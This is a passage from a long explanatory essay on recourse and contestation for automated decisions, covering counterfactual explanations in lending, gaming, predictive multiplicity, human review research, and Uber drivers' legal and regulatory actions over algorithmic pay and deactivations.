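The argument for this is strong where the lender has named a specific target. The applicant moved house and spent a year's extra earnings because of what the lender told her. She could not have predicted the change, while the lender at least knew it might retrain its model.

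*A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) argues that a lender has some obligation to meet the expectations it has created, but that keeping every past commitment could prevent it from making loans that would benefit lender, borrower and society. The paper suggests that a lender could take the counterfactuals it has already given into account when it retrains its model, and guarantee only some of them. The lender generally could not tell a particular client whether hers would hold.

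That would be fairer to applicants as a group, but it wouldn't help this applicant decide whether to move. A guarantee with an expiry date would be more useful to her. If the lender promised to apply the old pass mark for 18 months, she would know how long she had, and the lender could limit its losses if a recession followed. But lenders might then give vaguer advice, such as a reason code alone, to avoid setting a target they would have to honour.

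A promise would also benefit both sides more if the recommended changes made her more likely to repay. A lender that had to honour its advice would have good reason to check this before giving it.

### Improvement and gaming

Suppose the applicant had instead borrowed €6,000 from her sister and used it to halve her recorded debt. Her score would rise by 9 points, although she would owe as much as before. Researchers call this gaming, which means changing the prediction without changing the outcome being predicted. If an action makes her more likely to repay, they call it improvement.

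Companies often object that explanations invite gaming, which is a reasonable concern. Gaming can also hurt applicants. Ustun and colleagues point out that a person who learns how to get a loan, but not how to repay it, may default. Their own software can suggest changes that wouldn't help a person repay. Its suggestions for one 28-year-old include raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one.

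They would deal with this by showing applicants only the changes likely to improve both repayment and the score. They also note that, despite the risk of gaming, American law requires reasons for credit refusals and credit agencies offer simulators that show people how to raise their scores. Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as one case of a wider problem, which is that people can often change an input in several ways, while the lender has only one in mind.

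König and colleagues explain why gaming can also harm the people who follow the advice. They imagine a company that screens software engineers and has learned that good candidates tend to have either a master's degree or an active account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company could advise rejected candidates to get the degree or to be more active on the site. Getting the degree teaches them something, but GitHub activity is only a sign of skill, and free tools can fake it. Once many candidates use these tools, the activity no longer indicates skill and the retrained model stops using it, so candidates who followed the advice to be more active are rejected again.

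König and colleagues tested this in simulations, including one based on data on students' first-year college grades. Rejected applicants followed the advice, and the researchers then refitted the model to data that included these applicants. When the advice came from ordinary counterfactuals, the acceptance rate for these applicants fell by nearly 80% after the refit. When it targeted only causes of good grades, the rate did not change. The drop is close to a worst case, because the researchers had set the effort required for each change so that changing a mere sign of ability was always more attractive.

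Targeting causes doesn't fully guarantee a different decision either. In another of their examples, candidates without a degree are rejected only if they also lack initiative, which shows in their GitHub activity. If the rejected candidates all then get degrees, a degree becomes a weaker sign of a good candidate, and a retrained model may reject degree holders too.

The gaming objection is therefore a reason to choose recommended changes carefully, but only a weak reason to withhold advice altogether. The objection is stronger in fraud detection, where the people most eager to follow such advice may be fraudsters. In lending, the harder problem is finding enough changes to recommend. Much of a credit file resembles GitHub activity, since a late payment is usually a sign of money trouble more than a cause of it. A lender that removed all such signs from its model would probably predict repayment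 less accurately.

### Would people follow the advice?

All this assumes that people act on what they are told. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) distinguishes whether people follow a recommendation from whether following it improves their situation. Its loan experiment used language models in place of applicants. Software generated 200 plans for 39 rejected applicants, each of which would have changed the decision, and the language models rated how willing a person would be to follow them. They tended to rate plans with smaller changes higher, with a correlation of about 0.5. This may be a cheap way to test software, but language models don't have obligations such as rent and childcare, which could affect whether a person follows a plan.

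Research with people has mostly examined what they want from advice on getting a different decision. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews and psychological studies suggesting that recommendations should fit a person's needs and limits, and that people are more satisfied when they can rank their options. These stated preferences are weak evidence of what people would do if they had to save money for a year.

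None of these studies followed real applicants from a refusal, through the recommended changes, to a later approval. The success rates in the recourse literature come from applying the recommended changes to stored or simulated records, which assumes that everyone makes them exactly.

### What happened when borrowers saw their credit scores

*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports an experiment on how much people act on information about their own credit. It covered more than 400,000 customers of the American student lender Sallie Mae. From June 2015, all of them could see their FICO score, the most common American credit score, and two reason codes on the lender's website. A random 90% also received emails every three months saying the score was available. The other 10%, the control group, received no emails.

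According to the 2019 draft by Homonoff and colleagues, 21.4% of the people who got emails had looked at their score by the end of the first year, about 8 percentage points more than in the control group.

| Outcome after one year | Effect of receiving the emails | Estimated effect of viewing the score because of them |
|---|---|---|
| A payment at least 30 days late | 0.7 percentage points less likely | 9.0 percentage points less likely |
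| Credit score | 0.7 points higher | 8.2 points higher |
| Score of at least 620 | 0.4 percentage points more likely | 5.1 percentage points more likely |

The middle column is more reliable because it compares two randomly assigned groups. The last column attributes the whole difference to the minority who looked at their score because of the emails, which is correct only if the emails had no effect on anyone else. In the control group, 17.5% had a late payment and the average score was 676.

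A score of 620 was a common minimum for American mortgages, so the last row is the closest the experiment came to measuring a changed decision. The effect amounts to roughly 1,300 additional people above that minimum among the 326,609 who received emails throughout. Homonoff and colleagues did not record whether any of them applied for a mortgage.

The reason codes do not seem to explain the whole effect. About 30% of borrowers got a reason they could do little about, such as the length of their credit history, but late payments also fell among borrowers without a reason they could act on. In a survey that about 3,500 borrowers answered, those who had received emails were less likely to overestimate their score. They knew no more than the control group about which habits improve credit, which nearly everyone in both groups already knew. Borrowers seem to have learned more about their credit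 standing than about how to improve it.

A refused applicant has just learned that her standing is worse than she thought, so she may gain less from such news than these borrowers did. But she has a specific goal, and a counterfactual would give her a target that they did not have. It is hard to say which difference matters more. The experiment supports only modest expectations, since most people never looked at the page and the effect on late payments was no longer statistically significant after two years, though the effect on scores lasted better.

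The improvement was also much larger among borrowers who started with scores between 600 and 638. Their late payments fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4 points in the rest of the sample, which included borrowers with the lowest scores. Many of those with the lowest scores were already more than 90 days behind, and a reminder of their score would not have given them the money to catch up.

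### The same advice at different prices

A second loan applicant might have the same record and the same score of 34, but look after a sick parent and be unable to take on more work. She can pay off €2,000 of debt a year, which adds 3 points, and each year at her address adds 2. She would have 49 points after three years and 54 after four, so she would get the loan in the fourth year under the old pass mark and in the fifth under the new one. The applicant who moved for a better job would reach the old mark after one year and, at the same rate of repayment, pass the new one after two.

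Budde and colleagues account for such differences by defining recourse in terms of which actions each person can take and how difficult each action is for them. Before the software recommends anything, the applicant marks the inputs she cannot change and ranks the rest by difficulty. The carer would rule out income, so the lender would not send her a target of 46.

In their computer experiments, when people ruled out inputs completely, the software more often failed to find a change that would work or proposed an unrealistic combination. Rankings worsened the results less, but the software still sometimes recommended what people least wanted to do. Including personal limits also revealed differences between social groups that did not show up when the software assumed everyone could do the same things.

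Lenders would have to ask for private information to advise applicants well. Barocas and colleagues point out that an applicant's health, family and plans for further study all affect which advice suits her, but that a lender, unlike a lawyer, has no duty to act in her interest. It could use what it learns to steer her towards a more profitable loan. For instance, it might give her a counterfactual that shows how to qualify at a high interest rate, without mentioning that a cheaper loan would require different changes. A short list of alternatives would let her choose without disclosing her private circumstances to the lender.

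Some of the inequality comes from the model rather than from people's lives. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on a full sample and another on the same sample without anyone under 35, to imitate the shortage of young people in real credit data. They measured effort in percentiles, so moving from the median income to the 90th percentile counts as 40. The typical refused young adult had to move at least one input by 14 percentiles under the full model and by 66 under the other. Even personalized advice would not have made up for that difference, but a lender could have found it by running the same test before using the model.

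## Using an explanation to correct or contest the decision

Advice on how to qualify for a loan next time leaves all the work to the applicant. If the lender refused her by mistake, she should not have to earn more or wait several years. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestation, which aims to change a past one.

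### When a refusal is wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively correct if it matches the fact the decision-maker cares about. A lender cares whether an applicant will repay, and a school deciding whether to fail a student cares whether the student cheated. Refusing the loan applicant is normatively correct only if she would not have repaid.

Nobody can observe that in advance, so lenders estimate it from a person's record and accept some risk of being wrong. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows this rule:

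approve if P(repays | true income, debt and years at address) > τ

Here P is the real probability of repayment among people with that record, and τ is the minimum probability the lender has chosen to accept. If τ is 80% and 70% of people with the applicant's record repay, refusing her is epistemically correct, although she would probably have repaid. The lender's decision can depart from the rule because its model only estimates P, or because the data on file are wrong.

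Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest ground for reversing a decision to the weakest.

| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender is wrong about her: she would repay | Relevant facts that the model never received |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true record does not justify the refusal | Wrong data; equally good models that disagree |
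| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar record | A counterfactual, or a rule found by the method Anchors, that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar record | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

### What an odd explanation proves

Many scholars have hoped that explanations would expose mistakes by contradicting common sense. In an example Freiesleben and colleagues take from German credit data, a model refused a request to borrow 1,344 Deutschmarks. According to the nearest counterfactual, it would have approved a loan of 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, suggesting that asking for more money improved the applicant's chances.

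This model evidently has an error, but the error may be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344. In that case, a corrected model would refuse both.

The same gap appears with other intuitions. People expect similar applicants to get the same decision, a higher income not to hurt an application, and certain facts to be enough to get a loan. Anchors, which looks for a short rule under which the model almost always gives similar records the same result, can expose conflicts with the last of these intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if the intuition is correct, such a conflict only establishes an error somewhere near the person's record. If a sound rule covered the applicant herself, she could rely on it without the explanation. Intuitions also have exceptions. For example, a bank may rightly refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

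The model in the German example was easy to criticize. It was a decision tree that the researchers let grow without limit, and it was right in 68% of test cases, whereas approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. A better model should produce fewer oddities, but the logical gap would remain.

Huang and Grote set a lower standard, asking only for enough evidence to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision. Evidence that a model rewards people for borrowing more would seem to meet that standard, so an odd counterfactual can be useful even though it proves little about the person's own case.

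A counterfactual can prove more when the complaint is discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" describes the person's own case, and the decision is objectionable whether or not the prediction was accurate. Other cases need more evidence. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. To contest this, he would need to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also need to show that his illness had lowered his result but did not affect his work. He had reports from previous jobs to support the latter.

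Employers are unlikely to volunteer the most useful counterfactual, and checking every possible one takes many queries. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject a Black woman who would also have failed as a white woman or as a Black man, but would have passed as a white man. If the software can change or keep each of three characteristics, there are seven combinations to check, and with ten characteristics there are 1,023.

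### Wrong data

Suppose the loan applicant owes €1,000, but the lender's file still includes an €11,000 loan that she has paid off. With the correct debt, she scores 20 + 30 − 1.5 + 2 = 50.5, just above the pass mark of 50. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the lender should then reverse the refusal, since it could defend it only by doubting its own model. The incorrect debt is probably her best ground for contesting the decision, because she can prove the repayment with a bank statement.

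She first has to discover the error. Neither a reason code nor a counterfactual about her income would show her that her debt was recorded as 12. An attribution showing that debt lowered her score by 6 points might puzzle her, since she owes so little, but she couldn't tell from it what had gone wrong.

Huang and Grote reach the same conclusion using an invented mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. They suggest that the bank simply ask applicants to confirm the data it holds.

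According to PPC Land, Jason, the Dutch social housing applicant who never got a viewing, requested his data. It showed that software had put him in the wrong category at the first, automated stage of selection because it had miscalculated his income. Such errors can be hard to notice because someone who never gets an invitation has no refusal letter to question. A copy of the documents he had submitted might not have revealed the error, which was in the calculation. People therefore need to see the values that software derives from their data as well as the data they supplied. PPC Land does not report whether Jason got a home.

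Correcting the data doesn't always change the decision. If the loan applicant owed €2,000, she would score 49 and the refusal would stand. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which would let her enter a limited number of alternative records and see the results, so she could find out whether a correction would be enough before spending weeks on it. Huang and Grote want similar access so that people can test their own suspicions instead of relying on whichever counterfactual the lender picks. They accept that lenders would have to limit the number of queries to protect their models and people's privacy.

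### An equally accurate model that says yes

Now suppose that the debt of 12 is correct. The lender could have used a different formula, which predicts repayment just as accurately:

Score = 25 + 1.2 × income − debt + 2 × years at current address

This gives the applicant a score of 25 + 36 − 12 + 2 = 51, which is enough for the loan. When several equally accurate models give the same person different predictions, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. It can arise from arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training.

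Freiesleben and colleagues use the disagreement to calculate a minimum probability of error. Suppose the lender trains ten models by the same procedure, and three of them approve the applicant. If her record justifies approval, seven models are wrong, and if it justifies refusal, three are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. They recommend giving people this figure. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) similarly proposes reporting how much models disagree about each individual.

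However, the figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't mean that there is a 30% chance the applicant's refusal was wrong. It describes the lender's procedure before anyone knows which model it picked, but she already knows that the model refused her. If her record justifies refusal, all seven models that refuse her are right, including the lender's. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) explains that multiplicity concerns whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct. Ten models trained on the same flawed data can agree and all be wrong.

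The lender could also object that the alternative formula would approve far more people with a pass mark of 50. It gives the average applicant 75 points instead of 58, and people who narrowly passed under the original formula would average about 67. If the lender could fund only the same number of loans, it would need a pass mark somewhere near 67, and the applicant's 51 would fall well short. A fairer test would compare models that approve about the same number of people.

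It is also unclear how many people could use this argument. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research in which models disagreed most about people close to the pass mark, and disproportionately about members of minority groups. But *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that many different models can still agree about most individuals, so disagreement may be a far less severe problem than worst-case calculations suggest.

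Disagreement between models is a better reason to have a person look at a case than to reverse the decision automatically. Lenders could also adjust their models to agree more often, as *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity* proposes. That would make the decisions less arbitrary, but it wouldn't help an applicant if the adjusted models all rejected her.

### Facts the model never received

The applicant has lived at her address for only one year, but she spent the previous 12 in a flat that her landlord then sold. The model has no input for previous addresses. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence if they would change the decision. If software flags a student's work as cheating, the student might produce early drafts and handwritten notes, and Mary Louis had her record of paying rent on time.

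They support this ground with a proof that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, if the decision-maker draws the right conclusions from it. The proof works for a lender that approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, but it can fail for a stricter lender.

For example, a lender might require a 92% chance of repayment and have 100 applicants who each have a 95% chance. It approves them all, and about five default. If new evidence then shows that 50 of them are certain to repay and the other 50 have a 90% chance, the lender refuses the second group, about 45 of whom would have repaid. Its wrong decisions rise from about 5 to about 45, though it may still be better off because it avoids the defaults.

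The loan applicant avoids this risk if she chooses which facts to submit. But a reviewer may then discount her evidence, because she is unlikely to volunteer anything unfavourable. She also can't say how many points 12 years in one flat should be worth. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that she has to persuade someone that the new fact changes her chance of repaying enough to change the decision.

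An explanation can help someone contesting a decision work out which facts to bring. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. He is given a counterfactual explanation, which is that the model would not rate him as high risk if he ate meat. The likely reason is that vegans often get too little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much. He can therefore argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him. A doctor might not be persuaded, however, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue. Knowing whether a new fact will help one's case therefore takes expertise.

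### Is there a right to an explanation?

Philosophers disagree about whether institutions owe people explanations. Kate Vredenburgh's influential 2022 defence of a right to explanation rests on what she calls informed self-advocacy. As Huang and Grote present it, people need to be able to navigate an institution's rules in pursuit of their goals and contest its decisions about them. The argument seems to need four premises.

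1. People have a strong interest in advocating for themselves when institutions make important decisions about them.
2. They cannot do so without explanations.
3. They can do so with explanations, if necessary with expert help.
4. Providing the explanations does not cost institutions too much.

Few critics dispute that people have an interest in self-advocacy, though some doubt that it is enough to establish a right. The claim that people cannot advocate for themselves without explanations is too strong. Jason needed his data, and Louis already knew her best argument but had nobody to hear it. Behm's case supports the claim better, since he could hardly have complained about the personality test without knowing that it was the reason he didn't get the job.

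Taylor (2024) disputes that explanations make self-advocacy possible, arguing that they can miss the context or the factors that made the difference. Grote and Paulo (2025) add that laypeople lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret them. The experiments on SHAP and counterfactuals largely support this. Vredenburgh proposes providing case workers, who would know the law and the field and could suggest what to ask. A case worker who had heard about Behm's health and job reports might suggest checking how the test affected his result. Case workers make it more plausible that explanations help, but also make explanations more expensive to provide.

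Taylor and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) also object to the burden the right would impose. They argue that it would demand more transparency than anyone expects of service industries, public policy or even science, and so hold algorithms to a stricter standard than people. This is unconvincing for credit in the United States, where lenders must give reasons for human decisions too, but more convincing for hiring, because human recruiters seldom explain a rejection. However, an error in widely used hiring software can affect a candidate's applications to many employers, whereas a recruiter who misreads a CV affects only one application.

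Karlan and Kugelberg deny that the right exists. Taylor would instead assess how models affect society, and Grote and Paulo would have independent institutions certify that models are safe, much as regulators do with medicines. Such checks could find faults that no individual would notice, but they would not have helped Jason, because a system can work well on average and still get one man's income wrong. Huang and Grote object that these alternatives give individuals no role.

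Letting people see and respond to the data used about them is easier to justify than explaining the model's logic to everyone, because it costs less and people can often recognise an error in their own data without training.

### What a reviewer needs

Evidence helps an applicant only if someone on the deciding side can act on it. Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to end in negotiation, with the applicant holding the lender to its own aims, and they accept that their account works best when both sides want the right answer. Negotiation could work with a lender that loses business whenever it turns away someone who would have repaid. But a landlord with several suitable applicants loses little by wrongly refusing one of them, so Metropolitan had little reason to reconsider Louis.

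*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes what a reviewer needs. It mainly covers staff who check a system's output before a decision, but the authority considers the same points relevant to reviews afterwards.

Reviewers need access to all the relevant facts, including those the software lacks. In one of the authority's examples, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment. Reviewers also need to understand roughly how the system reaches its results. A reviewer who saw only the loan applicant's score of 34 would have no way to take her bank statement into account.

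People who review a system's decisions need enough time, which daily quotas can take away, and the authority to overrule the system without being punished. The document describes a manager who receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person. The manager can't correct the error because nobody has explained how to change anything in the system.

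The order in which reviewers see information also matters. Someone who first sees the label "potential fraudster" may interpret everything else with that label in mind. The authority suggests asking reviewers to decide some cases before they see the algorithm's result, then comparing their decisions with it.

An organisation can check whether its human reviews are meaningful by counting how often reviewers reject the algorithm's result, or by planting errors to see whether reviewers notice them, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025). Planting errors is the better test, because a reviewer who never overrules the system may be approving everything unread or may be working with a very good system.

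### Whether human review changes outcomes

The largest experiment on this question, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), took place at a selective American university. The researchers built two models that predicted admission about equally well but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score, even when the models disagreed substantially.

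In this case, human judgment kept arbitrary differences between models from affecting people. The officers may have weighed the score against essays and references, or they may have paid it little attention. The experiment can't show whether their decisions were right. Unlike Louis's landlord, the university did not use the scores as a cutoff.

Lee and colleagues also summarise studies of people who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation, with mixed results.

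| Setting | What happened |
|---|---|
| Child welfare hotline, Allegheny County | The gap between Black and white children in referrals for investigation was 9%, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone |
| Child welfare hotline, a separate study | Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it needed a supervisor's approval |
| Bail decisions, Kentucky | Judges overrode the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones |
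| Sentencing, Virginia | Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores, but were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores |
| Bail decisions, a randomised trial | Showing judges the risk score had little overall effect on their decisions |

The hotline study in which staff resisted wrong scores is the most encouraging for people whose data contain errors. *Better Together?* (2025), a child-protection experiment, also found that disparities by race, gender and social class were smaller when people oversaw the algorithm than they would have been if it had decided alone. But Lee and colleagues cite another study in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when recommendations were least accurate.

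The success of a challenge seems to depend heavily on the reviewer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges often override recommendations but that only some of them do better than the algorithm. A study of 62 judges suggests that the better ones are more skilled at picking out what matters from additional information. An applicant with evidence for overruling the algorithm, such as 12 years in one flat, will therefore benefit from it only if the reviewer can judge its importance.

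Most of this research concerns people who use an algorithm to make a first decision. People who review complaints have an advantage because the affected person can point to a particular mistake, but they may also be reluctant to admit that the organisation was wrong. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) analyses a test set of 27 appeals from an e-commerce company. Reviewers overturned 19 of the original decisions, though so few cases are weak evidence about appeals in general. The overturned cases involved an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 for the others.

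Stronger appeals may have given reviewers more to investigate. But if finding a mistake generally takes more work than confirming a decision, reviewers who are short of time will tend to uphold refusals, including wrong ones.

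## Help from unions, advocates, regulators and AI assistants

A person who wants a decision reversed has to obtain the information, work out what is wrong and persuade a reviewer, often while short of the money or housing the decision denied them. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argue in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that individual rights place this burden on the people least able to carry it. They write that even an ordinary request for one's own data takes a lot of time and persistence, and that the people who use such requests effectively are mainly journalists and insiders who know how the company organises its data. Legal aid is scarce, and the authorities meant to act for everyone else lack staff and expertise.

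Another objection would apply even to someone with unlimited time. Bias is usually an unintended result of patterns in the data rather than of a rule that penalises women or Black applicants, and it may be visible only in the results for everyone the system has assessed. Mary Louis, for example, could not have shown from her own rejection that Black and Hispanic voucher holders scored lower as a group.

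Edwards and Veale thought that many people using their rights at once might reveal such patterns, but doubted that overburdened individuals could organise this. Uber drivers in Britain and France have since tried it, with a union and several non-profits doing much of the organising.

### What 258 drivers' files showed

Uber used to take a fixed 25% of the fare from its British drivers. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, under which software sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber barred them from asking.

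Worker Info Exchange (WIE), a non-profit, requests drivers' data from Uber on their behalf. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed the data of 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

Few drivers could have done this alone. Uber typically answered each request with 40 to 45 files. The files had no trip number to link a passenger's fare to the driver's pay, so the researchers had to match the two by time. A column called "original fare" stopped showing the passenger's fare in February 2022 and apparently started again a year later. The researchers confirmed this with drivers and customers, and had to leave that year out of their analysis of Uber's share.

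Drivers helped decide what to measure. Uber counts working time from when a driver accepts a job, while a British employment tribunal also counted the time spent waiting for one. At a session with 15 drivers, participants called the tribunal's version "the real line" on the graph. By that measure, average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel and insurance, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after.

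Uber had said that its share of fares remained stable, and its average share was still 25%. But the median was 29%, and Uber tended to take a larger share of expensive trips, sometimes more than half the fare. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change.

The pooled data make it less plausible that pay fell because of bad luck or a driver's choice of hours, which a driver who saw only his own pay might have blamed. They don't prove that dynamic pricing was the cause. Some drivers blamed a recruitment drive that had put more cars on the road. The drivers were also volunteers who had contacted a campaign group, perhaps because they were already earning less.

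The audit is a good answer to the objection that one person's data cannot show a pattern, but a weaker answer to the objection about burden, because it took a non-profit and a team of Oxford researchers two years.

### Going to court for the reasons

Drivers found it harder to get reasons for a decision than to get their data. When Uber deactivates an account, the driver can no longer earn money through the app. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports an early success. A court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, ordered the company to reinstate a group of drivers within a week. However, the court ruled by default, without hearing Uber's arguments.

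Other drivers had to argue their cases in full, with support from WIE and the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely ruled in their favour in three cases, two against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the companies had to disclose which factors they had considered and roughly how much weight each had. They could withhold some details to protect their trade secrets, but not everything. The court required this disclosure only for fully automated decisions, which Metikoš regrets because an algorithm can be crucial even if a person makes the final decision.

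Uber argued that its staff in Kraków had investigated every fraud alert. The court was not convinced that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's summary of the case, *April 2023*. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers before deactivating them. In the other Uber case, WageIndicator reports, the court held that PDFs, which Uber had used to supply some of the data, were not the machine-readable format the law requires. This matters for pooling data, since software can analyse a spreadsheet of trips far more easily than a PDF.

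Six months later, two of the drivers still had no proper explanation. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* reports that Uber had sent them more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed, but nothing meaningful about the automated part of the decision. In October 2023 a district court found that Uber owed the two drivers €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, and that the total would keep rising until it complied. Like CK in Vienna, these drivers had won the right to an explanation but had not received one, even with help from a union, a non-profit and a specialist lawyer.

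### The French complaint and the fine

French Uber drivers went through regulators instead. More than 170 of them turned to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained on their behalf to CNIL, the French data protection authority. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss non-profit that helped drivers retrieve their data, dates it to 2019 in its press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP)* (2026). The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The investigation resulted in three fines.

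| Decision | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | €10 million | Failing to inform drivers properly |
| July 2024 | €290 million | Sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards |
| August 2026 | €824,990,000 | Automated deactivations, and telling drivers too little about them |

The last fine covers deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as apparently taking detours to increase the fare. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. The Dutch authority found that no human was involved in these decisions.

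Uber is appealing, and Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports its objections. The company says that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 in Europe whom it deactivated for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason, so the total over five years, including fraud suspensions, must be higher.

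The Ligue's complaint spared the drivers from having to sue Uber or deal with a foreign authority themselves, and the investigators could demand evidence from inside the company. But about six years passed between the complaint and the decision, and by then Uber had stopped the practice, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber is also contesting the two earlier fines. PPC Land cites an analysis that found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026.

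The drivers will not receive any of the €825 million, because such fines go to the state. If the decision survives the appeal, it should help them claim compensation, and PersonalData.IO is preparing a lawsuit for that purpose.

WIE has already started another collective action, about pay and the allocation of jobs, which concerns about 241,000 Uber drivers in the EU and Britain, according to Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. The summons, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, relies on a preliminary estimate by economists at the consultancy Oxera, who used data from drivers' access requests. Oxera estimated that 48% of drivers in the Dutch data earned less per hour because of the automated system, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, the figures were 66.7% and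 £5,337.

If these figures are right, about half of the Dutch drivers lost nothing, so no single driver's pay could prove or disprove the claim. Uber rejects the allegations. It says it does not adjust pay offers to a driver's individual behaviour, and that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips.

Litigation Finance Insider reports that Innsworth Capital, a commercial funder, has agreed to finance the action. Funders usually take a share of any compensation, which lets drivers sue a large company without paying lawyers in advance. But it also leads funders to choose cases with a lot of money at stake. A funder would have had little reason to back CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract unless thousands of people with similar refusals had joined her.

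### Disability budgets in Idaho and teacher scores in Houston

American lawyers have used disclosure to overturn whole systems, but they needed far more information than a notice contains. Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, pays for services that help Idaho adults with developmental disabilities live at home. In the early 2010s, the state set each person's budget with a formula, and many budgets fell without explanation. When people asked how the formula worked, the state called it a trade secret.

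The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the court made the state disclose the formula. The lawyers also obtained the underlying records and hired experts to examine them. The state had discarded most of the records because they contained errors or gaps, and had built the formula on the rest. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the system violated the recipients' constitutional right to due process, which requires the state to treat people fairly when it takes something away from them.

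With a good notice, each person could have seen which needs the formula counted and how their budget had changed. They could have used this to correct a mistake in their own assessment. They could not have learned from the notice that the formula came from unreliable data, because that was apparent only from other people's records.

In Houston, the school district rated teachers partly by a score that the software company SAS calculated from their pupils' test results, and teachers could lose their jobs over a low score. The teachers' union sued in 2014. Its expert got limited access to the software under a confidentiality order but could not reproduce the scores. The district did not check the scores itself. It had told teachers that it could not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might change other teachers' scores.

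In 2017 a federal judge allowed the union's due process claim to go to trial. The judge accepted that SAS could keep its software secret, but reasoned that the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. The union won this agreement without getting a full explanation of the scores, by showing that nobody outside SAS could check them.

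Both cases depended on public bodies' constitutional duty to treat people fairly. Mary Louis could not have used that argument against a private landlord, however little the landlord knew about her score.

### Information for workers' representatives

The drivers and teachers had to go to court partly because nobody was required to give their representatives the information earlier. Some European laws now require this disclosure. Since 2021, Spanish works councils, which represent a company's employees, have had a right to know the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions.

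Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026, in force since 5 October 2026, adds a right for individual workers. *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) explains that employers must tell workers in writing if they use automated systems. If a system helps decide pay, hours, tasks, promotion or dismissal, they must also explain its criteria and operating rules. New employees must receive this information before they start. Existing employees have to ask for it, and the employer then has 30 working days to answer. The employer can't simply refer them to the law or a collective agreement.

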